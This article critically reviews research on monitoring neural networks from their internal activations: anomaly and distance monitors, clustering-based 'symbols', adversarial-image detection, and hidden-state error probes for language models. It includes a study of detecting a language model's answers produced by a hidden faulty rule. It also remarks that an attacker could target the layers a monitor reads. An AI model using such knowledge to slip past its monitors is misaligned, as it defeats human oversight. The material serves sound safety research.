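| Boxes, weighted over classes | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The boxes are much better than confidence on far inputs and about equal to it on near ones. Including earlier layers improved the far results on CIFAR-100 but worsened the near results, presumably because early layers respond to edges and textures, which near images share with the training data. But on transformers, a newer type of network, the weighted boxes beat confidence on near inputs, scoring 0.82 and 0.83 compared with 0.74 and 0.77.

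Unfamiliar inputs that are near the training data may be hard to detect for a reason that a better distance measure cannot fix. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so it gave them very similar activations. Its computation on a dog was therefore familiar, even though dogs were new to it.

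Even when the activations differ, they may do so in only a few of hundreds of directions. The same researchers raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful directions. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one set of images made detection worse on others.

### Alice and Bob

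In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used distance monitors to test ARC's idea of flagging answers that a network produces for abnormal reasons. They trained two small language models, Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and to apply a faulty rule if it mentions Bob. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer anyway.

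The detectors learned only from trusted cases, which were Alice questions from the easiest quarter of each question set. The researchers then tested them on Alice and Bob questions from the hardest quarter. A detector had to give Bob's questions higher scores without also giving high scores to Alice's hard questions just because they were hard. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's easy answers but not its difficult ones.

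Some detectors used the activations directly. Others used estimates of how much the answer would change if part of the activations were replaced, for example by its average. For Llama, the researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activations as a few active features out of many. One of these detectors counted the active features that had never been active on a trusted case, which didn't require anyone to know what the features meant.

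| What the detector compares | Scoring rule | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Estimated effects on the answer | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Number of new features | – | 0.74 |

These average AUROCs are well above chance but far from perfect. Converting the activations to sparse features did not improve on using them raw. Another method did better by also using the unlabelled test questions to find directions in which activations varied more than they did on the trusted questions. It reached 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, but it needs a batch of new cases, so it can't catch the first bad answer as it happens.

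The results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the mean over all detectors for each task. An asterisk marks tasks where the model had barely learned to treat Alice and Bob differently.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 0.88* | 0.89 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
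| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52* |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53* |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42* |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic and unpredictably on everything else. Some of Llama's low scores are to be expected, because Llama hadn't learned to behave differently in those cases and the detectors had no difference to find. But Llama had learned to behave differently on populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did no better than guessing on average. Testing them only on arithmetic would not have revealed this.

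The science questions had a separate fault. The answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy ones and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, so Alice's hard questions differed from the trusted cases in a way unrelated to Bob.

Trying a different detector rarely helped. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of the feature-counting detector. The detectors tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers. All of them did well where Alice's and Bob's activations were far apart and badly where the activations overlapped. They could still have disagreed about individual questions, but Johnston and his co-authors suspect that most detectors based on activations make the same distinctions.

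Detectors based on estimated effects were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, one of them reached 0.96 on Mistral with its scores pooled across layers, while the local outlier factor on plain activations stayed near 0.5. But simply joining the two kinds of information did not improve the average.

The researchers also found a flaw in the original question sets, where every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every abnormal one contained "Bob". A detector could do well by responding to the missing "Alice" rather than to how the model reached its answer. The researchers therefore introduced 16 names for each character and used different names for the trusted cases and the test. After this change, the Mahalanobis detector's results on Mistral improved only on modular addition. On the other tasks they stayed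 the same or got worse, and on many tasks they got much worse.

Mistral barely changed its answers between the two characters in modular addition, but the detectors still separated them with an average AUROC of 0.88. The detectors must have been responding to something other than a change in behaviour, quite possibly the type of name. The researchers found this spurious code only because they knew how the prompts had been written. A developer monitoring a real system for unknown problems won't have that knowledge.

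### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so we can check whether the detectors responded to the rule or to the wrong answers. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.79 on questions where Alice and Bob would answer differently and 0.83 on questions where they would give the same answer. It was no better at detecting Bob when he was wrong. This suits ARC's aim of catching right answers that come about for the wrong reason, but for someone who only wants to catch wrong answers, every detection of a right answer is a false alarm.

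The opposite mismatch appears in the MNIST experiment. At γ = 0, the monitor missed 37 errors. Each of those misclassified images had the same on–off pattern in the monitored layer as a training image that the network had correctly classified as the digit it now wrongly predicted. γ = 0 is already the strictest setting, and making the monitor more lenient only causes it to miss more errors.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, argue that researchers have blurred this distinction by using the term "out-of-distribution detection" for both tasks. Activations depend on both the input and how the network processes it, so a strange vector could come from either. They would reserve the term for monitors that examine only the input and, like Ferreira and colleagues, would judge any monitor that uses activations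 by the errors it catches. Box monitors use activations, so they belong to the second group.

Their own example is a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing, with a box monitor built only from its correct detections. They propose measuring how many dangerous cases a monitor removes, how many it lets through and how many safe cases it rejects. Per 10,000 images, the MNIST monitor at γ = 1 removes 44 dangerous cases, lets 75 through and rejects 157 safe ones.

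Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, measured how much the distinction matters. They mixed familiar and unfamiliar images. Each monitor had to accept the familiar images that the network had classified correctly and reject both the unfamiliar images and the misclassified familiar ones. Their score, F1, combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of all familiar images that are both accepted and correct. The CIFAR-100 network classified only 77% of familiar images correctly, so even a perfect monitor would have scored about 87 out of 100.

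| Monitor | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence | 67.4 | 57.0 | 70.6 | 79.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 56.2 | 47.8 | 68.6 | 78.1 |
| Both together | 67.4 | 57.2 | 70.6 | 79.3 |

Replacing confidence with the Mahalanobis distance lowered performance by 9 to 11 points on CIFAR-100 but by only 1 or 2 points on ImageNet. Using both performed almost the same as using confidence alone.

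Other activation-based scores were more useful when combined with confidence. One of them, which compares correlations between activations, scored 46.1 by itself on far inputs for CIFAR-100, worse than the Mahalanobis distance. Combined with confidence, it reached 59.2, the study's best result on those inputs. A code that is a poor monitor by itself can evidently still add information that confidence lacks. On near inputs, however, no combination improved on confidence by more than 0.3 points.

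The same study found that getting better at one task can even make a network worse at the other. Training a network with CutMix, which pastes pieces of one image into another, made it better at detecting unfamiliar images but made its confidence a worse guide to its mistakes on familiar ones. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs generally did less well at detecting failures.

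All the F1 scores in the table are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best thresholds after seeing the test images. In a more realistic test, they set the thresholds using one kind of unfamiliar image and tested them on another. Combining confidence with an activation-based score then gave an F1 of 26.0, against 24.4 for confidence alone. The combination could have reached 31.9 with thresholds chosen for the new images, so most of its potential gain was lost when the kind of unfamiliar image changed.

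## Can codes found by clustering predict and check an image classifier's answers?

Box and distance monitors measure how unusual a code is. If someone also records which answers each stored code usually goes with, a monitor can predict an answer from a new code and check whether the classifier gave the same one.

Lee (2019), in *Library network, a possible path to explainable neural networks*, tried this on two classifiers, one for MNIST digits and one for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories). Lee built a library of activation patterns for each layer, adding a training image's pattern only if it differed enough from those already stored. Each stored pattern had a link to every class. A link grew stronger when a similar pattern came up and the network chose that class, and weaker when the network chose another. Lee then predicted the network's answers to new images, mostly correctly,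 by adding up the links of the few stored patterns most similar to each image's own pattern.

Each layer had its own library, so the layers could disagree. Lee found that they agreed less on images that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 200 normal and 200 altered images, the agreement score distinguished the two groups with an AUROC generally above 0.7. The test was small, and the attack targeted the classifier but not the libraries.

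In *Searching for Internal Symbols Underlying Deep Learning*, Lee and Vijayan hypothesized that networks develop "abstract codes, not necessarily recognizable to humans", and that these codes, which they call symbols, can make the networks' decisions more reliable.

### From a photograph to nine symbols

Lee and Vijayan studied four image classifiers trained on ImageNet: ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG19 and DenseNet121. They used pictures from 78 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including lions, jaguars, ambulances and acorns, with 200 training images per class. They recorded activations at four depths in each network, which they number as layers 1 to 4. Their method has six steps:

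1. **Locate the object.** A photograph of a lion may also show grass and trees. A separate detection model receives the classifier's answer, "lion", and draws a box around the lion. The researchers crop the image to this box and to four larger ones, and run all five crops through the classifier. They keep the box if at least one crop gets the original answer.
2. **Pool the activations.** They divide the box into a 3-by-3 grid and summarise each cell as one vector. In layer 4 of ResNet18, each of the nine vectors has 512 entries.
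3. **Drop the faint vectors.** If all of a vector's entries are below the layer's average, they discard it. Otherwise the most prominent cluster would be a vector of zeros.
4. **Reduce each vector to three numbers.** They use UMAP, an algorithm that finds each vector's nearest neighbours (here 50 of them) and then arranges all the vectors in a smaller space so that neighbours stay close together.
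5. **Cluster.** An algorithm called X-means keeps splitting clusters in two for as long as a statistical criterion favours the split, up to a limit of 1,000 clusters per layer. The centre of each cluster is a symbol.
6. **Translate new images.** They replace each of a new image's nine vectors with the nearest symbol.

The first step comes from an earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Having Second Thoughts?* (2023), which used it to reject doubtful answers. A crop can also confirm a wrong answer. In one of their examples, the classifier answered "paddle" to a photograph labelled "canoe", and the crop confirmed that answer.

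Lee and Vijayan built the symbols only from training images that the classifier got right both as a whole and in at least one crop. This left out images that the classifier had trouble classifying, although a monitor is most needed for images like those.

### The look-up table

The researchers next counted how often each symbol occurred with each class. Some symbols occurred with many classes, while others occurred almost only with one. These class-specific symbols were rare in early layers and common in late ones.

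Making these counts requires labeled images but no knowledge of what a symbol depicts, so the table works much like a probe.

To turn the counts into probabilities, Lee and Vijayan used a formula called softmax. If C(i, j) is the number of times symbol i occurred with class j, then

P(i, j) = e^C(i, j) / [e^C(i, 1) + e^C(i, 2) + … + e^C(i, 78)]

A new image has nine symbols, S₁ to S₉. The expected symbol score for class j is the average of their probabilities for that class:

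ESS(j) = [P(S₁, j) + P(S₂, j) + … + P(S₉, j)] / 9

The table predicts the class with the highest score. The score can also serve as a check. If j is the table's own prediction, a high score means that the symbols agree with each other; if j is the classifier's answer, it means that they fit that answer.

Softmax is an odd choice for counts because it depends on the difference between them and not on their ratio. Suppose a symbol occurred 12 times with lions, 7 times with jaguars and never with anything else. Lions make up 12/19 of its occurrences, or 0.63, but softmax gives about 0.99. This can change the prediction, as in this example with three symbols instead of nine:

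| Symbol | Times with lions | Times with jaguars | Lion, plain share | Lion, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 7 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| B | 25 | 20 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| C | 0 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | | | 0.40 | 0.66 |

The picture probably shows a jaguar if we use the plain shares, but softmax changes the answer to lion. With softmax, two symbols that occur slightly more often with lions outweigh one that has only ever occurred with jaguars.

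The score also depends on how much data the researchers counted. With twice as many images, symbol A might have counts of 24 and 14. The share would still be 0.63, but the softmax score would rise to 0.99995. With counts of 2 and 1, the softmax score for lions would be 0.09, because each of the 76 classes with a count of zero adds e⁰ = 1 to the denominator.

If each of the 15,600 training images gave one box and no vectors were dropped, each of 1,000 symbols would occur about 140 times on average. With counts that large, one class will often lead by five or more and take nearly all the probability. The expected symbol score is then roughly the fraction of the nine symbols whose most frequent class is j. This score is coarse and produces many ties, and a narrow lead counts as much as a large one. *Two out of Three (ToT)* (Lee and Vijayan, 2025), a follow-up study, uses the same formula, and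 neither study compares it with plain shares of the counts.

### How well the table predicts

The table predicted the correct class about 80% of the time using symbols from layer 4. It did much worse with symbols from earlier layers, but still significantly better than random guessing among the 78 classes, which would be right 1.3% of the time. So even the early symbols carry some information about the class.

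The table's 80% cannot be compared directly with the classifiers' usual accuracy figures, which come from choosing among 1,000 classes. But in the 2025 study, Lee and Vijayan also measured the classifiers on the same 78 classes, with the outputs for all other classes removed. ResNet18 scored 86.3%, VGG19 87.4%, DenseNet121 88.5% and ResNet50 90.6%. The table appears to be about 6 to 11 percentage points less accurate, though the comparison is rough because the table was scored on boxes and the classifiers on whole images. The table would not replace the classifier, so it is useful only if it helps to check the classifier's answers.

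Lee and Vijayan also built a table from the classifier's answers instead of the true labels, and it predicted the classifier's answers for new images. They say this raises the possibility that networks use symbols to make decisions. This agreement is weak evidence of that, because two methods that are usually right will usually agree, even if they work differently. If one is right on 80% of a set of images and the other on 86%, they must agree on at least 66%.

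In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) measured how well cluster numbers predict a network's answers. They clustered the activations at several layers of a network that sorts celebrity photographs into five hair categories (four colours and bald), and described each photograph by its sequence of cluster numbers. A second model that received only the last layer's cluster number, out of five, matched 71% of the network's answers. Adding the earlier layers raised this to 81%, and using 15 clusters in the last layer raised it to about 90%. More clusters than that hardly helped. The cluster numbers therefore kept most of the information needed to predict the network's answers, but in this test the second model still missed about a tenth of them.

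### Right answers and wrong answers

For all four classifiers, the expected symbol scores in layer 4 were significantly higher when the classifier was right than when it was wrong. Adding the three earlier layers gave about the same AUROC as using layer 4 alone.

Lee and Vijayan report no comparison between their method and the obvious alternative, the classifier's own confidence, which takes no extra computation. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for a similar method in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*. Their method also compresses activations, clusters them and counts how often each cluster occurs with each label. But it uses plain shares instead of softmax, lets a vector belong partly to several clusters, and needs no box around the object.

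For every image, their method produces a map of how strongly each layer's clusters indicate each class. The researchers create a reference map for each class by averaging the maps of training images that the classifier got right with high confidence. A new image's score is the similarity between its map and the reference map for the class the classifier chose.

The tests used CIFAR-100 and two classifiers, VGG16 and a vision transformer called ViT-B/16. The cluster score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83 on VGG16 and 0.87 on the transformer. The classifiers' own confidence did better, with 0.87 and 0.90.

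The order changes slightly at a practical threshold that lets 95% of correct answers pass. There, the cluster score lets through 63% of VGG16's errors and confidence lets through 65%. On the transformer, the figures are 55% and 57%. Both methods miss more than half of the errors, so neither is much of a safeguard at that threshold.

These results are the closest thing to an independent replication of Lee and Vijayan's work, and they give no reason to expect clusters to replace confidence for catching ordinary mistakes. They don't prove that Lee and Vijayan's score would also do worse than confidence, since the networks, images and formulas differ.

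### Unfamiliar images

Lee and Vijayan expected a trained network's layers to agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones. They tested this on 18 classes from NINCO, a collection of images chosen to be out-of-distribution for ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they used layer 4's symbols to pick the most likely of the 78 known classes. This pick was always wrong, because the images showed none of those classes. They then computed the expected symbol scores for the chosen class in layers 1, 2 and 3. As predicted, the scores for NINCO images differed clearly from those for familiar images.

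However, the researchers had located the objects by giving the detection model their true names. In practice, a monitor would not have the true name of an unfamiliar object. It could use the classifier's wrong answer instead, but the detection model might then box the wrong part of the picture or find nothing. The experiment therefore does not show whether the mismatch between the layers would still be visible without the true names.

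The method also discards information about how far a vector is from the training data, which the box and distance monitors rely on. It assigns every vector to the nearest symbol, however far away that symbol is, so only disagreement between symbols can reveal that a vector is unusual.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler added a safeguard against this to their detector. When a layer's activations are too unlikely under every known cluster, they record −1 instead of a cluster number. They then flag an image if its sequence of numbers was rare in training. The detector's average AUROC over seven kinds of unfamiliar image was 0.97 for each of three classifiers, compared with 0.85, 0.96 and 0.72 when using the classifiers' confidence.

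Those tests were fairly easy, since the unfamiliar inputs included pure noise and, for a face classifier, house numbers. One of the seven kinds of unfamiliar input also came from the same image collection that the researchers had used to choose the number of clusters. Capelli and colleagues found a much smaller advantage. For detecting photographs of places, their cluster score had an AUROC of 0.85 on VGG16 and 0.88 on the transformer, while confidence had 0.84 on both. On house numbers, the cluster score matched confidence or did slightly worse.

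### Learning new classes without retraining

When a network trains on new classes, it often loses what it learned before. Lee and Vijayan suggest that symbols could help identify new classes until someone can retrain the network properly. An unfamiliar animal may still produce a characteristic mixture of familiar symbols, and a new look-up table could record which mixtures go with which new class. This leaves the network unchanged, so it keeps what it has already learned.

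They randomly split the symbols from the 18 NINCO classes in half. In one half, they counted how often each symbol appeared with each new label, then used those counts to predict the classes in the other half. They repeated this with 100 random splits. Accuracy was around 40 to 50% for all four networks, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

So the symbols carry information about classes that weren't used to create them. This is better evidence for reusable codes than the 80% on familiar classes, where the network had been trained on the same labels. But it doesn't show that symbols are a good way to extract the information. The natural comparison is a simple classifier trained on the uncompressed activations with the same number of labelled images, and Lee and Vijayan don't report one.

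The true labels are a bigger problem here than in the detection test, because the detection model needed the name of the object's class to find it in a test image, and the table was supposed to predict that class. The 40 to 50% is therefore the accuracy for objects that someone has already identified and located.

### Tampered images

Lee and Vijayan used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, to alter their test images slightly so that the classifiers got them wrong. They first tested whether they could detect the tampering from the symbols alone, by computing each layer's expected symbol score for the class that the layer 4 symbols indicated. The AUROC was close to 0.5, no better than guessing.

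The attack barely changed the symbols. Those in layer 4 predicted the original class about as accurately after the attack as before it. If an attack made the classifier label a lion as a ladybird, most of the lion's symbols would remain and still be consistent with each other, so a monitor that checked only for inconsistent symbols would miss the attack.

The researchers therefore computed the score for the classifier's answer instead. In the example, the symbols fit "lion" well and "ladybird" badly, so the score for "ladybird" is low. This score did differ significantly between normal and tampered images for all four classifiers. Neither the code nor the classifier's answer would have revealed the tampering without the other.

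The classifiers could still choose any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but the table covered only 78, so Lee and Vijayan had to leave out every image that the classifier put in any other class. That left 1,161 boxes from tampered images and 4,002 from normal ones for ResNet18, and 765 and 4,133 for DenseNet121. Most of the successful attacks were probably never scored, and the result may not hold for them.

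As with NINCO, the researchers had help locating the objects, this time from the labels of the untampered images. In the 2025 study, Lee and Vijayan stopped using boxes for test images and computed the symbols from the whole image, because the true labels would not be available and the boxes found in tampered images were "highly inaccurate".

The system in that study combines the classifier's original answer, its answer to a blurred crop of the object, and the two classes that the symbols rank highest. If the original answer and the crop's answer disagree, the system checks whether the symbols' top class matches either of them. If it doesn't, the system tries the second class, and if that doesn't match either, it gives no answer. On tampered images where the system gave a final answer, it was right 60 to 90% of the time, with the lowest accuracy for VGG19 and the highest for a vision transformer.

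This is an improvement on a classifier that an attacker has fooled, but much of the improvement comes from the blurring. Without it, the classifier often gave the crop the same wrong answer as the full image. With enough blurring, the two answers differed on more than 80% of tampered images. The symbols were used to help choose the final answer, and the results don't show how often the crop's answer would have been right without them.

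Capelli and colleagues again provide the missing comparison with confidence. They also tested feature squeezing, a method that ignores the network's internals and checks whether the answer changes when filters simplify or smooth the image. The AUROCs for detecting four kinds of attack were:

| Attack | Classifier | Clusters | Confidence | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | VGG16 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
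| Basic iterative method | ViT-B/16 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Projected gradient descent | VGG16 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Projected gradient descent | ViT-B/16 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Carlini–Wagner | VGG16 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Carlini–Wagner | ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| DeepFool | VGG16 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| DeepFool | ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The basic iterative method and projected gradient descent make the classifier give wrong answers with high confidence, so its confidence can't be used to detect these attacks. The clusters clearly help here. The Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks stop when the wrong class is barely ahead, so low confidence is already enough to detect them.

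Feature squeezing beats the clusters on three of the four attacks on VGG16 but only one of the four on the transformer. On VGG16, it adds about 290 times the classifier's own running time, while the clusters add about 3 times. For these attacks, part of the case for looking inside the network is that it is faster.

In all of these experiments the attacker was trying to fool the classifier and had no reason to disturb the clusters. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) helps to explain why the codes survive such attacks. It attacked the final answer of a ResNet152 and used linear probes to trace the effect through the network. The attacker's chosen class became more probable only in the last layers. But attacks aimed at early or middle layers mainly disrupted the layers they targeted. An attacker who knew about the monitor could therefore target the layers it reads, perhaps while also attacking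 the output. Lee and Vijayan's results don't show how well the symbols would withstand that.

### Did the clustering find the symbols or create them?

Lee and Vijayan assume that a network has a limited number of symbols, and that each activation vector is one of these symbols plus a negligible remainder. Clustering can't test this assumption, because a clustering algorithm can divide points into groups even when there are no gaps between them. Such groups can be useful even if they don't reflect real divisions in the activations.

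The number of symbols they found looks more like a setting than a discovery:

| Layer | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960 | 967 | 837 | 895 |
| 2 | 940 | 992 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Layers 3 and 4 reached the limit of 1,000 symbols in every network, so the algorithm might have found more without it. Lee and Vijayan report that they didn't raise the limit because many symbols occur with the same classes and could be merged. If so, layer 4 has fewer than 1,000 distinct symbols when those that occur with the same classes are counted as one.

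Reducing 512 numbers to three adds further uncertainty. UMAP is designed to keep neighbours together but can distort larger distances, and its result depends on settings such as the number of neighbours. Lee and Vijayan don't report repeating the whole procedure with other settings and a different random start, which would be a simple way to check whether the same vectors end up together. The uncertainty may not matter much for a monitor, since predictions based on an arbitrary grid can still be good, but it matters a great deal for the claim that networks have symbols of their own.

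Even a stable cluster may not represent the class that most of its images belong to. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs after adding a red patch to most of the cats and a blue patch to most of the dogs. One sequence of clusters contained 4,578 images, of which 4,526 showed dogs, so a look-up table would link it firmly to "dog". But 4,576 of the images had a blue patch. The clusters reflected the patch, and when the researchers randomised the colours, the network's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54%. They could detect this because they had added the patches themselves. Lee and Vijayan's boxes offer some protection against such spurious codes because they cut out most of the background, but they can't remove a cue on the object itself.

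An image's cluster can also change when the network still classifies it correctly. Kroeger and Bindschaedler shifted the celebrity photographs by up to 5% and resized them by up to 10%. Only 78% of the cluster assignments stayed the same, while the network's accuracy was still 92%. They see this as an early warning that the network is becoming unstable, but many of those warnings would be false alarms for someone who wants to catch wrong answers.

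Lee and Vijayan describe the aim of their 2024 study as "searching for positive evidence of the existence of internal symbols", not fully surveying ways to find or use them. They acknowledge that they covered only a small part of ImageNet, that some codes may be in single units instead of whole vectors, and that they ignored how symbols interact with each other and with the background. They also tested only convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and said it was unclear how to look for symbols in transformers. The 2025 study extended the method to one vision transformer, but it still used image classifiers and small subsets of ImageNet.

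## Do a language model's hidden states reveal errors that its output does not?

Clusters of activations rarely catch an image classifier's ordinary mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does. Improving on the output is harder with language models, because their output offers more than one sign of confidence. A user can check the probability that the model gave each token it wrote, ask how sure it is, ask it to check its answer, or repeat the question several times and see whether the answers agree.

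An error probe is worth adding only if it catches errors that these signals miss. An accurate probe can still catch no additional errors, because it may just be measuring the model's confidence in another way.

Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups trained probes that could often tell true statements from false ones, in papers such as *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) improved error detection by probing the exact tokens that state the answer, but found that the signal differs from one skill to another.

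### How to build an error probe

A language model's hidden states are the vectors it carries through its layers. An error probe is a classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether the model's answer is right. To build one, researchers ask the model many questions with known answers, label each response right or wrong, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. They train the classifier on these labeled states and test it on new questions.

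The classifier is usually a logistic regression. It computes the same weighted sum as any linear probe, here called s, and then turns it into a probability:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Researchers fit the probe by finding the weights that make the known labels as probable as possible. A hidden state can have more than 5,000 entries, and there may be only a few thousand labelled answers, so the probe could memorise its training examples. Researchers usually penalise large weights to reduce this risk.

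The choice of token matters because each hidden state can depend only on the text up to that point. A probe at the end of the question has to predict whether the model will answer correctly, while a probe at the end of the answer can also use the answer itself. Many researchers probe a layer about 70% of the way through the network.

Errors are hard to label reliably. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that many "wrong" answers to school maths problems came from a length limit. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. With 448, 94.2% of the readable answers were correct. A probe trained on the labels from the 224-token limit would partly learn to predict which answers would exceed it.

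Kirin also found that the probe stopped reading too late. On a set of logic puzzles, the probe read everything before the line marked "final answer" and was supposed to predict whether that answer would be right. But in 56% of cases, the model had already stated the correct conclusion in its reasoning.

### Choosing a fair comparison

Output signals also need careful measurement, because a poorly measured one makes any probe compared with it look good. One common method asks the model whether its answer is true and reads the probability of the word "True". *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examines a widely used program that does this. At the position where the program reads the probability, Qwen3 models were usually about to write something else, often an option letter. "True" and "False" together typically had a probability below one in ten million. The confidence score was no better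 than chance on multiple-choice exam questions and worse than chance on trivia.

A baseline can also be easy to beat even when it works properly. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates right answers from wrong ones. They took 50 multiple-choice questions, fed the model each question with each possible answer, and recorded the hidden state at the last token. For every question, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right answer, then averaged these differences across questions to get the direction. To answer a new question, they picked the option whose hidden state was furthest along this direction.

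On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the direction beat the model's own probabilities by 10 to 32 percentage points across five models. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the score rose from 48% to 80%. A logistic regression trained on the same 50 questions did about as well, so the result applies to ordinary probes too.

However, the baseline was the average probability the model assigned to each option's tokens when given only the question. This average depends heavily on wording, since a familiar phrase is more probable than a rare one whether or not it answers the question. The model was also never given the options together, whereas the usual method is to list them all with letters and compare the probabilities of the letters.

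Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a model's hidden states contain more information about correctness than its output uses. But they show only that hidden states predict correctness better than one way of reading the output does, and a better way might narrow the gap.

The gains were largest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where the direction raised accuracy from 29–40% to 72–81%. The hidden states may contain something here that the output doesn't. But the researchers had fitted that direction to 50 TruthfulQA questions, and they interpret it as separating well-calibrated answers from overconfident ones, so it may reflect the kind of answer the benchmark rewards. A direction fitted to science questions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 points.

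These experiments test whether hidden states can be used to pick the right answer from a list, which isn't quite the same as detecting the model's own mistakes. In another test, a model wrote five answers to each trivia question, and the researchers used the direction fitted to science questions to choose among them. The chosen answers were right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answers, while perfect choices would have been right 46.7% of the time. The researchers attribute this result to the different format of the answers. Even where hidden states do no better than the output, combining the two could still help.

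### What hidden states add to everything else

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested the combination directly. They first built the best error detector they could without hidden states. It used the question, the text and format of the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. For the first task below, it also used the model's stated confidence. They then added the score of a hidden-state probe and measured the gain:

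gain = AUROC(output + hidden states) − AUROC(output)

The experiments tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the models had to give the catalogue number of a software weakness or attack technique from its description. An answer counted as an error if it included a number that doesn't exist. The other task was multiple choice.

| Task | Model | Output | Hidden states | Both | Gain |
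|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recall | Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice | Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The probe has its highest AUROC, 0.944, on recall, but it adds the least there, with a gain of only 0.002. Li and his co-authors also found a way to raise the probe's own AUROC on recall to 0.978, but the gain rose only to 0.004.

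The gain also shrank when the baseline improved. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, but the first baseline used only the text of the chosen option. When the researchers included the whole response in the baseline, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039.

The recall test puts the hidden states at somewhat of a disadvantage. The same catalogue numbers could appear in the training and test data, so a detector could learn which numbers were fake. For Qwen, a detector that saw only the number reached an AUROC of 0.983. The baseline also left little room for improvement. The gains in the table are more alike when measured as a share of the right–wrong pairs that the baseline put in the wrong order. They are then 14% for both recall results, 16% for Qwen on multiple choice and 24% for Llama on multiple choice. The last figure falls to 17% with Llama's full response. Hidden states seem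 to add something, but much less than one would expect from a probe's AUROC alone.

### Is the probe just recognising hard questions?

Models get hard questions wrong more often, so someone could predict many of the errors just by knowing how hard each question was. An error probe might also be relying only on difficulty, which anyone could estimate from the question without looking inside the model.

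Kirin tested this on logic puzzles with Ouro-RLTT, a small language model that runs each token through its layers four times. A probe used the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning to predict whether the eventual answer would be right, only in cases where the model had not yet stated an answer. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token probabilities. But on 1,164 further questions, the token probabilities plus simple facts about the question did about as well as the hidden states. Adding the hidden states to these raised the AUROC by about 0.05, which could have been chance.

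Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so the probe could not rely on how hard the question was. The probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. This is good evidence that it detects more than difficulty, but the result comes from only 73 pairs, and the same test was inconclusive on school maths and on a second version of the model.

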